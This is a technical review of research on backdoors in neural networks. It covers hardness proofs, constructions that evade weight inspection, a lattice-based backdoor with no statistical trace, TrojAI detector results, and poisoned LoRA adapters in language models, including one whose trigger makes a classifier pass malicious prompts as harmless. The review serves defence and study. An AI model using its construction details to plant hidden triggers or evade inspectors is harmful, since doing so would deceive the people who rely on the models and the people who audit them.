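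| Dataset and network | Accuracy before → after | Attack success | Same trigger, clean network | Attack success after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% | over 99% |
| House numbers, ConvNet | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% | 71.1% |
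| House numbers, ResNet18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| House numbers, ViT | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% | 56.2% |

The headline success rates, 93.5–99.6%, are for CIFAR-10 only. On traffic signs, success varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24–29 percentage points, although an attacker could make several attempts and keep the best. Choudhary and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their own results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

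They also ran three detectors on 90 backdoored networks and 90 noisy references, and report a mean advantage of 0.12. This is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored networks and the share of references that a detector flagged, measured in groups of ten. With groups this small, even a useless detector would often score between 0.1 and 0.2 by chance, so the raw counts are more informative. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the backdoored networks and 31 of the references, FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, and UNICORN flagged 28 and 15. UNICORN may have detected some difference, but far too little to be useful.

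All three detectors rely on trigger inversion. Choudhary and colleagues describe the set as covering "parameter, feature, and input-space analysis", but none of the three examines the weights themselves, even though their guarantee is about weights. DFBScanner, a weights-only detector, would have been an obvious choice because it examines the last layer, which this attack always edits.

They argue that testing more detectors is unnecessary because the proof covers every efficient detector. That is true only if the networks they tested meet the proof's conditions.

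### Whether the proof covers these networks

The proof requires θ, the strength of the hidden direction relative to the noise, to be much smaller than k√(log d / t). ResNet18's last layer has d = 512 features, k is 22, and t is 10 because there are ten classes, so the limit is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report that θ was at least 419 times k for this network, or about 9,200, which is more than 500 times the limit. For the other two networks, the lowest strengths they report are about 280 and 440 times the limit.

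They respond that θ/k does not increase systematically with d across their three networks, which they call compatible with the requirement. But the requirement is that θ becomes vanishingly small compared with the limit as d grows, and the experiments don't show this, since θ is hundreds of times the limit in all three networks. The limit is an asymptotic formula without an exact constant, so a small excess might not matter, but with an excess this large the hardness assumption does not apply to these networks.

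At these strengths, an inspector with the original weights could probably recover the hidden direction s as well as notice a change. Suppose the inspector subtracts the original last layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 from the backdoored one. The noise in ΔW would have singular values of at most about 26τ, while the hidden direction would add one of about 300τ, whose direction would match s almost perfectly. In an appendix, Choudhary and colleagues recover s in much the same way, by subtracting the noisy reference from the backdoored network. An inspector wouldn't have that reference, but the original should work nearly as well because the noise is so weak by comparison. Nobody appears to have published this test with the original weights.

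An inspector can also identify some of the backdoored networks by their accuracy. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy references were 86.8% accurate on average and the backdoored networks 78.3%. If the accuracies in each group roughly follow a bell curve, an inspector who answered "backdoored" whenever accuracy was below 85% would have an advantage of about 0.9. The game allows this test because the inspector can draw labelled images from the same source as the training data. The test would not work for the ViT on CIFAR-10, where the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

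The proof also requires the secret direction to be random, but in the experiments the attacker derived it from the encoder's response to the trigger because this made the attack more effective. The direction is then sparse only after a change of coordinates. An inspector has the same encoder and could run the same search for triggers to get a list of candidate directions. Choudhary and colleagues expect each run to give a different direction, but they don't report how much the directions differ.

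None of this invalidates the mathematical argument. An attacker who used a random direction and a much smaller θ might satisfy the conditions, but the experiments don't show whether such a backdoor would still work.

### Who would publish a noisy network

Even where the proof applies, it covers only the comparison with reference weights that have had random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that these weights are no longer natural, since nobody's training program produces them. An honest publisher has no obvious reason to add such noise to a finished classifier.

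Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this point and argue that it doesn't matter. The noisy reference behaves like the original, so a sound detector must classify it as clean. If the detector can't distinguish the noisy reference from the backdoored network, it will then miss the backdoor. This reasoning is correct for a detector that must classify every possible network correctly. But a repository could adopt a cruder policy and reject any file that seems to contain added noise, or that differs from the published original without an explanation. This policy would wrongly reject some harmless files, but hardly any honest publishers would be harmed. The same objection applies to Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated networks.

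A repository that doesn't have the original would need some way to recognise the noise, and it is unclear whether one exists. In Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, random weights don't reveal the backdoor, because the honest training program also produces them.

### Using directions the network already has

In the same month as Sparse Backdoor, Eggen and colleagues proposed a backdoor that needs no artificial noise. It uses the directions that a trained classifier must already contain to separate its classes. They pick a source class and a target class, find the direction in one layer that best separates the two, and keep only its largest entries. They then rescale the layer's weights to strengthen that direction and search for a faint pattern that pushes images along it. The extra layer they use for this ends up linear, so they can merge it into the output layer and restore the original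 architecture.

They tested ResNet18 and ViT classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and bowel tissue, in 16 combinations of network and classes. The trigger worked on 85–100% of images from the source class. Clean accuracy fell by nine points in the worst case, but by at most one point in nine of the 16 combinations.

Much of this success comes from the trigger rather than the edited weights. In unedited classifiers, similar patterns already worked on between 0% and 96% of images. For one pair of blood cell types, the edit raised the trigger's success rate on a ViT from 0% to 89%. For one pair of tissue types, it raised the rate only from 96% to 100%. Eggen and colleagues accept this and conclude that every trained network already contains such channels, so an attacker only has to find and strengthen one. This also makes it hard to distinguish a backdoor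 from an ordinary adversarial weakness.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can detect the backdoor. They show that detection amounts to deciding which of two distributions the weights came from, but neither distribution is known for trained networks. The secret direction isn't random here, and they grant that a strong inspector could estimate it. They argue that trained weights are naturally strong in such directions, so a test would raise too many false alarms. This fits the finding that ROME edits are hidden among the learned directions of Llama 3, but Eggen and colleagues didn't measure a false alarm rate.

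An inspector could train several clean classifiers on the same data and measure how strong the separating directions usually are. Eggen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the customer lacks the data or the computing power. That assumption is plausible for a small company but less so for a large repository.

Their experiments instead show that the backdoor withstands several defences, none of which tests for a strengthened direction in the weights. Neural Cleanse missed it in all 16 combinations. Pruning, clipping the largest weights and adding noise to the weights usually left it working well, although clipping cut one success rate from 88% to 35% and pruning cut another from 98% to 44%.

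### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when inspection cannot detect a backdoor, a user can sometimes make it harmless without knowing whether it is there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods need only the model's answers, not its weights. They build on random self-reducibility, which means that the correct answer for one input can be worked out from the correct answers for random inputs.

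In a textbook example of this, inputs are strings of bits and the task is to say whether certain positions contain an odd number of 1s. To get the answer for an input x, the user picks a random string r and makes a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The user gives the model these two strings instead of x. The correct answer for x is "odd" exactly when the correct answers for the two strings differ. Each string is completely random on its own, so a trigger in x has no effect.

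If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority answer over 11 different choices of r reduces the error rate to about 3 in 100 million.

The method works because the correct answers follow a rule that links different inputs. It works however the attacker built the model, as long as the model is right on most random inputs. Nobody knows such an exact rule for recognising photographs or answering questions, so the method is not yet a practical defence for most uses of neural networks.

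Anyone can fine-tune a network, and Choudhary and colleagues tested this defense on Sparse Backdoor. They retrained only the fully connected layers, making 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images. Results varied widely by network and dataset. For ResNet18 on house numbers, attack success fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. For the ConvNet on traffic signs, it fell to 4.9%, which is lower than the same trigger achieves on a clean network. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors in the ConvNet and the ViT still worked more than 99% of the time. A defender who had more images or also retrained the encoder might have done better.

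Accuracy did not indicate whether the repair had removed the backdoor. After a single pass, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy recovered from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%, but the backdoor was intact.

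## Backdoors that leave no statistical trace

The backdoored weights in the random-feature construction and in Sparse Backdoor differ from clean ones, and an inspector with unlimited time could find the difference by trying every possible secret direction. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that even this inspector would struggle to detect, because backdoored and clean networks come from almost the same distribution. However, it works only in an unusual kind of network and gives its owner only limited power.

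### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, taken over all events E.

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 56%, so the distance is 0.06. If both coins are equally likely to be tossed, the best way to guess which one was used from a single toss is to answer "the second" for heads and "the first" for tails, which is right 53% of the time. More computing power wouldn't help, because one toss contains no more information.

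Whatever an inspector computes from the weights, the result is a rule that classifies each weight file as backdoored or clean. The inspector's advantage in the cryptographers' game is the probability that the rule flags a backdoored file minus the probability that it flags a clean one. This advantage can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and clean files.

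If a backdoored first layer is close in distribution to a clean one, and the same training program builds the rest of the network on each, the complete networks are at least as close. This is because applying the same process to two distributions can't increase the statistical distance between them.

### Three conditions on the network

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

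- The first layer compresses n inputs to a smaller number m. Its weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1, and training never changes them.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much. This excludes the ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small number such as 0.01, is allowed.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the 0 to 255 of pixel values.

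Random compression is a standard technique because it shrinks data while roughly preserving the distances between data points. The condition on the later layers ensures that two inputs with nearly the same final output also had nearly the same output after the first layer, so the proof can consider only the first layer.

The third condition matters because any compressing layer loses information. A layer that turns 784 inputs into 256 outputs has at least 528 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. Anyone can compute these directions with basic linear algebra, but their entries are fractions, and rounding them to small whole numbers generally makes the output change again. Finding a direction with small whole-number entries that barely changes the output is hard.

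### A vector that the first layer almost erases

The trainer chooses such a direction in advance, as a secret vector z with n entries, each randomly +1 or −1. The trainer builds the first layer, A, so that Az is close to zero. Because the layer is linear, A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is almost equal to Ax. Adding z to any input x therefore hardly changes the network's output.

The trainer makes one small correction to each row of A so that its product with z is 0. Suppose n is 4, z is (1, −1, 1, 1), and the trainer draws the random row (0.5, −0.3, 1.2, −0.4). Its product with z is 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Subtracting 1.6/4 = 0.4 times z leaves (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, −0.8), whose product with z is 0. With 784 inputs, the correction is much smaller. The product is typically about 28, so each weight changes by about 28/784, or 0.04, while the weights have a typical size of 1.

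If every product were exactly zero, an inspector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor, because a clean random matrix almost never maps any vector of +1s and −1s to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues instead make each product a small random number between −κ√n and κ√n, and choose κ large enough that clean matrices also have vectors whose products all fall in this range. For a given vector, a random row's product falls in the range with probability of about 0.8κ, and there are 2ⁿ possible vectors. A clean matrix with m rows therefore has about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ such vectors on average, which is at least 1 when κ is at least about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m).

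The trainer's procedure still has a slight bias. It is twice as likely to produce a matrix with twice as many of these vectors, because twice as many choices of z lead to that matrix. If every matrix had the same number of these vectors, the backdoor would leave no statistical trace. Most of the proof shows that the number varies little from one matrix to the next.

### The two bounds

The theorem makes one promise about detection and another about power:

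- The total variation distance between backdoored and clean networks is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.
- The backdoor's strength grows like 2^(n/m), divided by some smaller factors.

Strength is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest difference the owner ever gets between x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the owner can always get two outputs closer together than an efficient outsider can, even though the outsider has all the weights.

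For a network that compresses a million inputs to a thousand, √(m/n) is about 0.03, and the logarithmic factor raises it to about 0.08. If the theorem's unspecified constant is about 1, even a perfect inspector would be right at most 54% of the time. The main term in the strength is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Each layer with a leaky ReLU can reduce the strength by a factor of 100, so 32 layers could reduce it by a factor of 10⁶⁴, but more than 10²⁰⁰ would remain if the later weight matrices barely distort distances.

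Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound on detection can't be improved much, because a simple test nearly reaches it. The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The correction removes each row's component along z, which lowers the total by about 1 per row. In the example, the total is about a billion and normally varies by about 45,000, while the correction lowers it by only about 1,000, so the test would be right about 50.4% of the time.

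The guarantee about detection needs no unproved assumption, unlike every guarantee for the constructions in the previous section. The guarantee about strength relies on the unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a whole-number vector that a random matrix maps anywhere near as close to zero as z. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), which the three researchers wrote with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, links this problem to hard problems on lattices. In the example, vectors exist with κ as small as about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the best known efficient method only finds vectors with κ of about 0.03.

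The assumption looks sound for now. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, though only at sizes far beyond those in use. The backdoor relies on plain learning with errors, which uses unstructured lattices, and Anthropic said its other results made it more confident in those. If someone broke the assumption, the backdoor would be just as hard to detect, but outsiders might be able to do what its owner can.

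### Why the 2022 backdoor scores below 1

Bogdanov and colleagues score Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor below 1 on this measure, because outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor's key provides. The 2022 proof shows only that the weights are hard to tell from clean ones. It does not rule out ways to change the network's answer without the key.

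Bogdanov and colleagues' condition on the later layers lets them rule out such shortcuts. Any two inputs with nearly equal outputs would give an outsider a solution to the lattice-based problem, even if the outsider had not found z.

### Ankle boots and collision searches

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. They trained an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. An ordinary classifier wouldn't have met their conditions, because its last layer reduces each image to ten class scores.

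The frozen first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the conditions still allow useful learning. To change the image more, the researchers added a scaled-up z, after making all the images greyer to keep the pixel values within range. The greying lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to its altered copy's embedding than to another ankle boot's.

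The theorem guarantees little for a network this small. The main term in the strength, 2^(784/256), is only about 8, and the theorem divides it by a factor of about 450 before counting any distortion in the later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the total variation distance for networks of practical size to future work, but adding up the squared weights would identify the backdoored network about 58% of the time. If a trainer supplied 50 such networks, either all clean or all backdoored, the combined total would correctly distinguish the two cases about 92% of the time.

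They say they can make the distance between the two boot embeddings orders of magnitude smaller than usual, depending on how much statistical undetectability they require. For a matrix of this size, the trade-off between the backdoor's strength and its undetectability is severe. The best vector z in a clean matrix would leave each of the 256 outputs within about 4 of zero, where 28 is typical. Clean matrices don't have a much stronger z.

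In a separate test, the researchers planted a very strong z in single layers with 100 inputs, then tried to find a comparable vector without knowing z. The table shows the length of the output for each vector, so smaller is better. The last three columns show results from methods an outsider could use, and for two of them the researchers kept the best of 100 runs.

| Outputs (m) | Planted z | Changing one input | Algorithm "Cool" | Rounding an exact solution |
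| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector did 200 to 400 million times better than the outsider's best alternative. The outsider's vectors could contain only −1, 0 and 1, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect that allowing values up to 128, for example, would improve them by a factor of at most 128.

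The researchers also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on layers with up to 50 inputs. LLL can find z when κ is extremely small, because z then stands out from all other whole-number vectors. With 50 inputs and 15 outputs, it failed when κ was about 10⁻⁵ or larger. The researchers expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger layers.

These results are for a backdoor that the theorem doesn't cover. At such small values of κ, a clean matrix has practically no chance of containing a vector like z, so anyone who found one would have proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the difference may still be undetectable in practice, which would make the guarantee computational, like those in the previous section. They checked the weights only by testing whether each row of one matrix followed a bell curve. Every row passed,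 but the test doesn't depend on the order of the weights, so it could not have detected z.

The sizes are also small for a claim about hardness. With 100 inputs, an outsider could split z into two halves, list the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible contributions of each half, and look for a pair that cancels. This would take enormous storage, but a large data centre could do it.

### A collision is not a chosen answer

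This backdoor, unlike the others, makes the network keep its answer when the input has changed. Bogdanov and colleagues call the resulting pairs of inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, and suggest that an attacker could use them to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems.

However, the attacker can only use pairs of inputs that differ by z or a small multiple of it, and z is a random pattern. On a photograph, z looks like noise, which a good image model should ignore anyway. The attacker can't make the model treat a shirt as a boot. The attack could matter more for inputs such as loan applications, where each number has its own meaning, although changing every number would be conspicuous.

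Few deployed networks have an untrained random first layer, and most use activation functions or narrow final layers that violate the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect their result extends to other kinds of compressing matrices, but they haven't proved it.

Within those limits, even an inspector who fully understood the weights could not tell whether anyone had tampered with them. With unlimited time, the inspector could try all 2ⁿ vectors and find z, but clean networks contain such vectors too, so finding one wouldn't show that anyone had planted it.

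If someone edited z into a finished network, an inspector who also had the original could compare the two. Every row of the difference in weights, ΔW, would be a multiple of z, so the signs in a single row would reveal the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues' trainer avoids this by planting z before training, so there is no original to compare against.

Reusing z across networks would also let a defender find it. Ten networks of the Fashion-MNIST size together have 2,560 first-layer rows, far more than their 784 inputs, so the combined matrix no longer compresses. Its smallest singular value would be about 23 if the networks were clean. If they shared a z of the strength that clean matrices allow, that value would be only about 4, and the corresponding direction would be almost exactly z.

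A customer can prevent the attack, without having to detect it, by requiring the trainer to generate the first layer from a public random seed that the trainer didn't choose.

### Proof of who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same secret, z, to prove ownership. Once the trainer reveals z, anyone can run the network on z and on a string of zeros. If the outputs are almost identical, the person who supplied z must have helped make the network, because outsiders can't find such a vector efficiently. This scheme adds no components and leaves the network's accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas Ngo and colleagues' ownership scheme needs a signature verifier that an inspector would notice.

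Once the trainer reveals z, anyone can repeat the proof. Bogdanov and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that they know a suitable z without disclosing it. They expect these proofs to be reasonably efficient because the check is simple.

Their guarantee covers the network as the trainer released it. A thief could choose a new vector and subtract from each row of weights its component along that vector. For a network with 784 inputs, this changes the weights by only about 4% of their typical size. The thief would then pass the same test on the stolen copy, and the real trainer would need a dated copy of the original to settle the dispute.

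## Weight detectors tested on many backdoored models

Cryptographic constructions show which backdoors can stay hidden in principle. Researchers have tested weight detectors for ordinary backdoors on thousands of models, and some detectors score almost perfectly. But nearly all of those backdoors were introduced through training. The scores apply to hand-crafted backdoors only if editing the weights directly leaves the same patterns in them as training does.

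### TrojAI's hidden test models

Most of this evidence comes from TrojAI, a series of competitions, or rounds, that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began running in 2020. For each round, an evaluation team trained clean and backdoored models for one kind of task, and research teams competed to tell them apart. Some models recognised road signs and had a coloured polygon as the trigger. Others detected objects in photographs, and one of these overlooked a zebra if it had a patch on it. Other models answered questions, classified malware, or steered an agent across a grid with lava squares. In one lava round, a backdoored agent that saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross walked into them.

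In each round, the evaluators published one set of models for teams to build their detectors with and kept the test set on NIST's computers. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which the computers ran offline on the hidden models before posting the score. Reese and colleagues explain that this stopped teams from studying the test models by hand or learning their triggers. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could still improve by trial and error. The evaluators held back another set of models to check for this.

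Over time, the evaluators published fewer models for training detectors, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored. They wanted detectors that work without many examples, but most weight detectors need many.

### Summary statistics and singular values

A team from the International Computer Science Institute built one of the detectors that train a simple classifier on statistics from each layer. The team measured the median, spread and skew of the weights, as well as extremes, averages, norms and singular values. The detector could also analyze each channel of a layer separately, which can pick up a change that an average over the whole layer would dilute.

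One of these statistics is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 3. If a strong trigger detector raises one of these values to 3, the stable rank falls to (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.2.

One option for the classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The method took 9 to 50 minutes on most rounds, but 34 hours on one object-detection round because the team extracted so many features and singular values from that round's models.

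### Networks that ignore the order of neurons

Statistics that a person chooses in advance may miss the signs of a backdoor. A team at SRI International therefore trained a neural network detector to learn its own statistics from weights, and required that reordering the suspect model's neurons not change the detector's output.

The constraint makes the problem much smaller. Suppose the input is three weights, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A general formula with terms up to second order has 13 coefficients. If the result must be the same for every ordering of the weights, the formula has to be

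a + b(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + c(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + d(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²,

which has only four. With a thousand weights, the constraint reduces 1,001,001 coefficients to the same four.

In a weight matrix X, the rows and columns can change order independently. The quantities that stay the same are sums over chains of entries, such as

Σ XᵢₖXₗₖXₗⱼXᵢⱼ, taken over all i, j, k and l.

This sum equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, so spectral inspection is a special case of what such a network can compute. SRI's network alternates sums of this kind with ordinary layers, so it can learn other combinations too.

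The drawback is memory use. Ten layers with a thousand neurons each needed more than the 24 gigabytes on the team's graphics card. In most rounds the team gave the network histograms of the weights and eigenvalues instead of the raw weights. In a round on malware in PDF files, the suspect models were small enough for the team to try both. The raw weights gave an AUC of 0.80 and the histograms 0.67, which suggests that the histograms left out useful information.

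### Linear classifiers on raw weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a much simpler detector. It multiplies each of a model's weights by its own learned coefficient, adds up the results, and classifies the model as backdoored if the total is high.

A network can have millions of weights, but TrojAI published between 120 and 288 training models in the rounds for which the final report gives this method's results. The detector therefore has to choose which weights to use. It rates each weight by the AUC it would achieve alone, and keeps 1,000 weights from the 25 most informative arrays.

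This selection can easily pick weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. With 60 clean and 60 backdoored models, such a weight would typically have an AUC within about 0.05 of 0.5, but the best of a million would reach about 0.75 by chance. A detector that relied on such weights would score well on its training models and fail on new ones, so a good score on hidden models is much stronger evidence that a detector works than a good score on published ones.

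Two adjustments make the weights of different models easier to compare. If the models all started from one known network, the detector subtracts that network's weights from each model's. If they started from different random weights, the detector sorts the weights within each array by value. For example, (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). Sorting removes the effect of neuron order, but also all information about where each weight was in the array.

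Sorting helped a great deal on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models started from random weights. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, and for Vision Transformers that recognised traffic signs, from 0.44 to 0.90. On ResNet classifiers from a TrojAI round, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. TrojAI's image models of that period generally started from published pretrained networks, so the positions were probably meaningful and sorting threw them away. (Reese and colleagues also give an AUC of 0.99 for a sorted version on that round as a whole, and don't explain the difference.)

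### Results by task

The table shows the AUCs Reese and colleagues report for the three methods. The linear classifier is the version without sorting, and a dash means they give no result.

| Round | Summary statistics | Order-insensitive network | Linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Malware in PDF files, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
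| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| Lava grid, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
| Random lava grid, 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| Malware in Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware in network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | – | – |

The order-insensitive network's scores come from the hidden test models. Reese and colleagues don't specify this for the other two methods.

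Summary statistics worked almost perfectly on the first two malware rounds and poorly on the third, which used network traffic. The PDF models had only two to seven layers and took as input 135 facts about each file, such as its page count. The network-traffic models were much larger ResNets whose input was the first 784 bytes of a connection, arranged as a small image. The third round also had only 48 published models to learn from, compared with 120 in each earlier round. Either difference could explain the drop. The evaluators published 384 training models for a repeat of the traffic task a month later, but the table of results for this method doesn't include that round.

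A detector can have a respectable AUC and still give very misleading probabilities. TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that always answers "50%" gets 0.69. On the network-traffic round, the summary-statistics detector ranked the models better than chance but scored 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than answering "50%" every time.

The linear classifier failed most clearly on the 2023 object-detection round, where none of its seven versions scored above 0.56. The best competing method scored 0.93, so the backdoors were detectable. A trigger in these rounds could delete, move or relabel a detected object, or add a false one. SRI's team, which also failed on this round when it analysed gradients, suggested that such varied triggers may leave inconsistent traces. A linear classifier needs many backdoors to shift the same weights in the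 same direction.

### Why large models are harder, and why a reference helps

The summary-statistics team kept the dataset and trigger fixed and found that detection got worse as the models got larger. Their explanation is that a strong backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny weight changes, while one in a small network needs bigger changes to individual weights.

Suppose a trigger raises all n inputs of a neuron by 1, and the backdoor needs to raise the neuron's total by 1. Adding 1/n to every weight is enough. Weights in a layer with n inputs typically have a size of about 1/√n. With 100 inputs, each weight changes by 0.01, a tenth of its typical size. With 10,000 inputs, each changes by 0.0001, a hundredth of its typical size. An inspector who knew the trigger could add up the right weights and see the same total shift in both layers. Without the trigger, the inspector has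 to search more weights in the larger layer for a smaller change in each.

Reese and colleagues caution that the models in such comparisons differ in more than size. A classifier has more features to learn from in larger models, so it needs more training models to avoid being misled by chance. Some architectures may also show backdoors more clearly than others of similar size.

These problems are worst for large language models. TrojAI's two rounds on detecting backdoors in such models provided 11 and 12 training models, far too few for a method that has to choose among millions of weights. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially once the models became larger.

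A reference model helps because subtracting it leaves only what fine-tuning changed. In TrojAI, without subtraction, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering and from 0.96 to 0.90 on the first object-detection round in the table. Subtraction made no difference on the two lava rounds, probably because those agents had no common starting network to subtract. Even with subtraction, the classifier did poorly on the 2023 object-detection round.

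### Adapters at 3 and 7 billion parameters

LoRA adapters should be the easiest case for weight inspection. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that achieved perfect scores on three families of language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each.

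The detector computes five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, that value's share of the singular values' total, how evenly the rest of the total is spread, the overall size of the update, and whether a few entries are much larger than the others. A linear classifier combines the resulting 20 numbers. The largest singular value was a weak clue by itself, with an average AUC of 0.62–0.65. Its share of the total was a better one, at 0.75–0.83.

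In some adapters, the backdoor's output could be read from the weights. The poisoned models produced the word "HACKED", and in Llama the strongest direction of one matrix pointed towards tokens from that word. The first such token ranked about fifth on average at a poisoning rate of 5%, but was usually outside the top 20 at 1%.

The test was easier than real screening would be. The training and test adapters had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". The adapters also changed only one layer, so the whole backdoor had to be in the matrices that the detector read.

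Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used adapters that changed 196 matrices throughout the model. The adapters trained Qwen2.5 to label prompts as malicious or harmless, and the poisoned ones also made it label a malicious prompt as harmless when the prompt contained the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For the version with 1.5 billion parameters, Lelle measured the typical size of the changes in each matrix and calculated how much this size varied across the 196 matrices. This one measure was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.00, though the smallest gap was only 1%.

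In the version with 7 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of about 0.65. It was higher for the poisoned adapter in 49 of the 76 possible pairings of the 19 poisoned adapters with the four clean ones. Lelle tried 19 such statistics. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and could catch only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without also flagging a clean one.

Lelle traced the drop to the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. Yet the poisoning was more effective in the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples gave 96% attack success on average, compared with 31% in the smaller one.

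Lelle's result is compatible with the perfect scores on 3-billion-parameter models, because a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled adapters can combine clues that are useless separately, and neither study tried that at 7 billion parameters. But the two studies' findings differ on what a backdoor looks like in the weights. Lelle found that measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than chance, and concluded that the poisoning had made the adapter's changes to the weights slightly larger throughout the model. The findings may differ because Lelle's backdoor only had to select a label the model already used, while "HACKED" was an output unrelated to the ordinary task.

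Lelle's thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the statistic that had worked best on Qwen scored 0.56, while a related one scored 1.00. The 1.00 is weak evidence because the test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A useless statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

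The clean adapters also learned nothing beyond the basic task, so the comparison can't show whether the statistic detects backdoors specifically or any extra learned behavior. An adapter trained with a harmless additional rule would be a useful control.

### Reading a trigger without running the model

Unlike these classifiers, the scan that Khilar designed to recover part of a trigger needs no examples of backdoored models.

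Let x be the vector that represents a token at a given layer of the original model. Multiplying x by the weight difference ΔW shows how much fine-tuning changed that layer's response to the token. The token's raw score σ is the length of the result, averaged over the matrices that receive the token's vector. Khilar calculates x by running the original model, which the inspector trusts, and never runs the suspect model.

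To find each token's usual range, Khilar computes the same scores for differences between clean fine-tunes. If a token's scores there have an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, its final score is

z = (σ − μ)/s.

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, and its clean scores average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its final score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, and its clean scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its final score is 5, so it ranks above "the". Khilar tried the ranking with and without this step in three backdoored models, and found the trigger every time with it and never without it.

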